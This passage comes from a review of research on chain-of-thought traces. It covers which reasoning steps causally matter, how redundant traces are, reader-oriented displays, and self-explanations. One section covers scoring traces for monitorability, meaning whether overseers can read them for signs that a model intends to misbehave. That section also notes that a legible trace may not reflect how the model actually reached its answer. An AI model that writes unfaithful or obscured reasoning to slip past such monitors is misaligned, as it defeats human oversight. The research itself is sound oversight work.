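Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the network and found attention heads (components of circuits) that focus on a few earlier sentences. In a separate test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much each later sentence changed. Both methods agreed only weakly with resampling, with average rank correlations of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers consider the correlation for the blocking test substantial, because blocking and resampling measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, a list of the most important sentences would depend heavily on the method.

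### Steps that are necessary and sufficient

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask whether a whole trace is sufficient for the right answer and whether each step in it is necessary. In slightly simplified form, they define three probabilities:

PS = P( A_S = y | A ≠ y )

PN = P( A_S′ ≠ y | A = y )

PNS = P( A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y )

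Here y is the right answer, A is the model's original answer, and A_S is its answer when it follows trace S. S′ is S with one step replaced and everything after it rewritten. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that S would turn a wrong answer into a right one. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that replacing the step would turn a right answer into a wrong one. PNS is the chance that S leads to the right answer and S′ does not.

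If the original trace always leads to the right answer, researchers can estimate PNS from k rewritten traces:

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) · Σⱼ V(S′ⱼ)

V is another model's score for each rewritten trace, based on both the trace's logic and its answer. The program goes through the steps in order and drops those whose PNS is below a chosen threshold.

In the example, suppose V is 1 for every rewritten trace that reaches 19 and 0 for the rest. The earlier percentages then give sentence 3 a PNS of 0.70 and sentence 4 a PNS of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps sentence 3, the decision to check, and drops sentence 4, the conversion. The conversion is replaceable, like each of the four facts behind the loan, because the model needs to check its answer but can do so in another way.

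The table shows what happened when the model rewrote its own traces on four sets of problems.

| Problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| Advanced competition mathematics (AIME) | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |

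Most steps were unnecessary on the easiest mathematics problems, but hardly any were on the hardest. The higher accuracy doesn't show that models reason better in fewer steps, because the program uses the right answer to decide which steps to keep. This also limits the method's use for explanations, since it finds the steps that support a correct answer, whereas people often want an explanation because they suspect the answer is wrong.

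### Testing a step with its context intact and disturbed

Resampling every sentence of an average trace takes more than 14,000 runs. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a cheaper test that also works for wrong answers. They slightly change the numbers in one step, make the model answer immediately, and see how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

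TTS(s) = ½ · ( |E_intact| + |E_disturbed| )

E_c = P( y* | context c, original step ) − P( y* | context c, altered step )

Here y* is the answer the model gives after its full trace, and c is either the intact or the disturbed context.

For example, we could change sentence 6 to "So the number has 21 bits." With the earlier sentences intact, the model's confidence in 19 might fall only from 95% to 85%, because sentence 5 already determines the answer. With the earlier numbers disturbed, it might fall from 70% to 10%. The score is ½ · (0.10 + 0.60) = 0.35. If we had tested only the intact context, the sentence would have seemed much less important.

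Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that changing it shifts the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model's traces on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

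The scores seem to pick out steps that models can do without. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its own traces on competition problems then shrank from 732 to 488 tokens (words or parts of words), with no loss of accuracy. That is a reduction of a third, not the 66% stated in the paper.

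"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after each step, so they miss any effect the step has on later reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues rejected this method because it undervalues plans. Changing numbers is also a poor test of a step such as "Wait, let me check this", which contains no numbers. The share of steps that had no effect may therefore be lower than these figures suggest.

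However, some self-checks do seem to have no effect. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier numbers in one example, and the model gave a wrong answer even though the trace still contained a correct check. They could make models use such checks, and correct earlier mistakes, by adjusting the models' internal activity.

### How much of a trace a model can do without

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measure how early they could cut off a trace and still get the right answer:

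k* = the smallest k for which the model answers correctly after its first k steps

ρ = 1 − k*/N

N is the number of steps in the trace, and ρ is the trace's redundancy. If the model first answers 19 after sentence 5 of our six-sentence trace, ρ is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%.

The researchers tested four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, using only traces that ended in a correct answer. They then gave the same shortened traces to another model, GPT-4o mini, to see how much of each trace an outside reader would need. The table shows the results for the harder set.

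| Model that wrote the trace | Average number of steps | Redundant for that model | Redundant for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 46 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 32 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 62 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Across both sets of problems, redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% for the models that wrote the traces and from 31% to 60% for GPT-4o mini. Even on the hardest problems, it ranged from 46% to 85% for the models that wrote the traces.

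In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, a single step was enough for at least half of the traces. The models may have been able to solve many of those problems without any trace, but the measure cannot show this because it always includes at least one step. It also stops at the first right answer, even if that answer was a lucky guess that the model would have abandoned a few steps later.

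The difference between the two readers matters more for explanation. Qwen3 could do without 91% of its trace, but GPT-4o mini could do without only 31%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better at mathematics and so need less help. Either way, steps the writer didn't need were useful to another reader. GPT-4o mini is only a stand-in for a person, but many people would presumably need more help than it does.

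Zhai and colleagues also give a reason why traces become so long. They prove that if training rewards right answers regardless of length, no finite average length is optimal, since extra steps don't reduce the reward. They recommend penalizing length, which would make models cheaper to run but could also remove the steps an outside reader needs.

### Added content and added length

Longer traces could help a model because of what the extra text contains, or because writing more gives the network more computation before it answers. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested these explanations with 25 models. They had each model solve the same problem many times, then paired traces that followed the same plan, with the long trace having at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the short one.

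On competition mathematics, the longer traces from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average, which is practically no difference. The longer traces from five models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family were 1.9 points more accurate. When a longer trace did better than the shorter one it was paired with, the extra text was more likely to contain checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem. Restating or elaborating on earlier points made no difference.

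In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite traces in short and long versions with the same reasoning, then hid numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The longer versions usually improved accuracy by one to four percentage points. When they hid every number, the benefit of the longer versions grew. Filler of the same length with no reasoning gave none of that benefit.

Wang and Reid conclude that the function of the extra text matters, rather than its length. They also cite earlier research in which meaningless filler helped models trained to use it, so length may sometimes matter. Their results suggest that developers should be more careful about cutting checks from an explanation than about cutting repetition.

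### Does the trace contain enough for a reader?

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want people to be able to read traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They score each trace from 0 to 4 on two qualities:

- Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning. A trace scores 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question, and 4 if it is easy to follow throughout.
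- Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. It scores 0 if it contains none of the necessary steps and 4 if it contains them all.

Coverage is a form of sufficiency for the reader. Our six-sentence trace would score 4 for coverage. Without sentences 4 and 5 it would score lower, even if the model could still give the answer 19.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the traces. To test this scoring, the researchers damaged good traces, for example by encoding the text or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected. They then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and reasoning problems that the models had solved. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

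| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Emmons and colleagues deliberately do not penalize traces for being long or for exploring wrong paths, because they are measuring whether the necessary reasoning is present and understandable, which can be true of a long trace. That makes sense for monitoring, where missing a sign of misbehavior is worse than reading too much. But a near-perfect score doesn't mean a busy person could find the important step in a long trace. Length did count indirectly in a few cases, when Gemini gave lower legibility scores to traces it judged repetitive or convoluted.

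The scores also don't measure faithfulness, so a clear and complete proof gets full marks even if the model reached its answer some other way. Emmons and colleagues use hard problems partly to reduce this risk, because a model is more likely to depend on its written reasoning when it can't solve the problem without it. Zhai and colleagues found less redundancy on harder problems, though it was still substantial.

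### Displays and traces designed for readers

People find full traces hard to read. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who looked for mistakes in a sample trace. Many described traces as too long, repetitive or badly organized, and some couldn't connect conclusions to the statements that supported them. One user started with the plan, another with key assumptions and results, and another with repetition, as a sign of difficulty, so no single short version would have suited them all.

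Chen and colleagues built a display called ReasonDiag that groups the steps of a model's reasoning, draws links between them and flags likely errors, while keeping the original text available. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Nobody used the plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't show how much the display helped. In a separate test, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors in a reasoning trace on average, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

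*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared structured displays of reasoning traces with plain text. A language model divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarized each phase. Readers could open a phase to see the original sentences. The 18 participants used the plain text and two versions of the display, one arranged as blocks and the other as a timeline.

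| Result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy (0–2, median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (1–7, median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| People who judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The displays made the model's strategy easier to describe than plain text did, which one participant called "a book without chapters". They didn't help people judge the answer or finish faster, but the questions were easy enough that nearly everyone judged the answers correctly anyway, so the study could not have found much improvement in accuracy.

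Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the trace itself by prompting models to write self-contained steps. Each step was to state its goal, assumptions and result, so that a reader could check it without remembering the others. This made the responses about three times as long. The largest model's accuracy stayed about the same, at 95.9% compared with 95.3% for ordinary traces.

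In one experiment, 37 people saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary traces. The new format got slightly higher ratings for ease of use (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7) and usefulness (5.8, compared with 5.4), but the people who saw it judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. Only 13 of the 37 ever recognized a wrong first answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary traces. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, so the format may have done no harm, but there was no evidence that it helped people catch mistakes. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have offset the benefits of the clearer structure.

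Summaries of traces had no clear advantage in Palod and colleagues' experiment either.

### Can people predict a model from its own explanation?

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its reasoning helps people predict its other answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a related question. They did this first without an explanation and then with one, either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

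The 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Both increases may be partly due to participants considering the question a second time.

People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Other details misled them. For example, an explanation about mail carriers mentioned more dangerous jobs, so one participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. This supports leaving out persuasive details that do not determine the answer, though doing so requires knowing which details those are.

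Hong and Roth also had AI models make the predictions. Explanations helped these models far more than they helped people, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification written afterwards. The extra steps in a trace may therefore add little for a reader who only wants to predict what the model will do next.

### What a trimmed trace leaves out

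Choosing steps by their effect on the answer can leave out what a reader needs. A model that could check its work another way could do without the conversion in sentence 4, but that conversion is part of the only argument for 19 that the reader has. Self-contained steps repeat facts the model already has so that the reader doesn't have to look for them.

An auditor may need even the steps that led nowhere. One of Chen and colleagues' participants examined a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to identify the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977. The model had collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped him without making the necessary comparison. A method that keeps only what supports the final answer would delete that part of the trace, but it showed the participant a gap in the model's reasoning. The model had also introduced some statistics with phrases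 such as "I'm not sure" and later treated them as established. If a summary left out those doubts, the reader wouldn't know the model had been unsure.

A model deciding on a loan might write in its reasoning that the applicant lives in a poor district, then approve the loan for other reasons. Deleting that sentence might not change the decision, and the applicant may not need to see it. But an auditor looking for discrimination would need to see it, because the same observation could decide a closer case.

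Including every step may also mislead readers. A reader who sees "Let me double-check" followed by a correct calculation may trust the answer more, even if the check had no effect on it. An explanation could keep such a step and mark it as having had little measured effect, much as Lai and colleagues grayed out words instead of removing them. None of the studies of trace displays has tested such marking. It would also require access to the full trace, which many companies do not give users.
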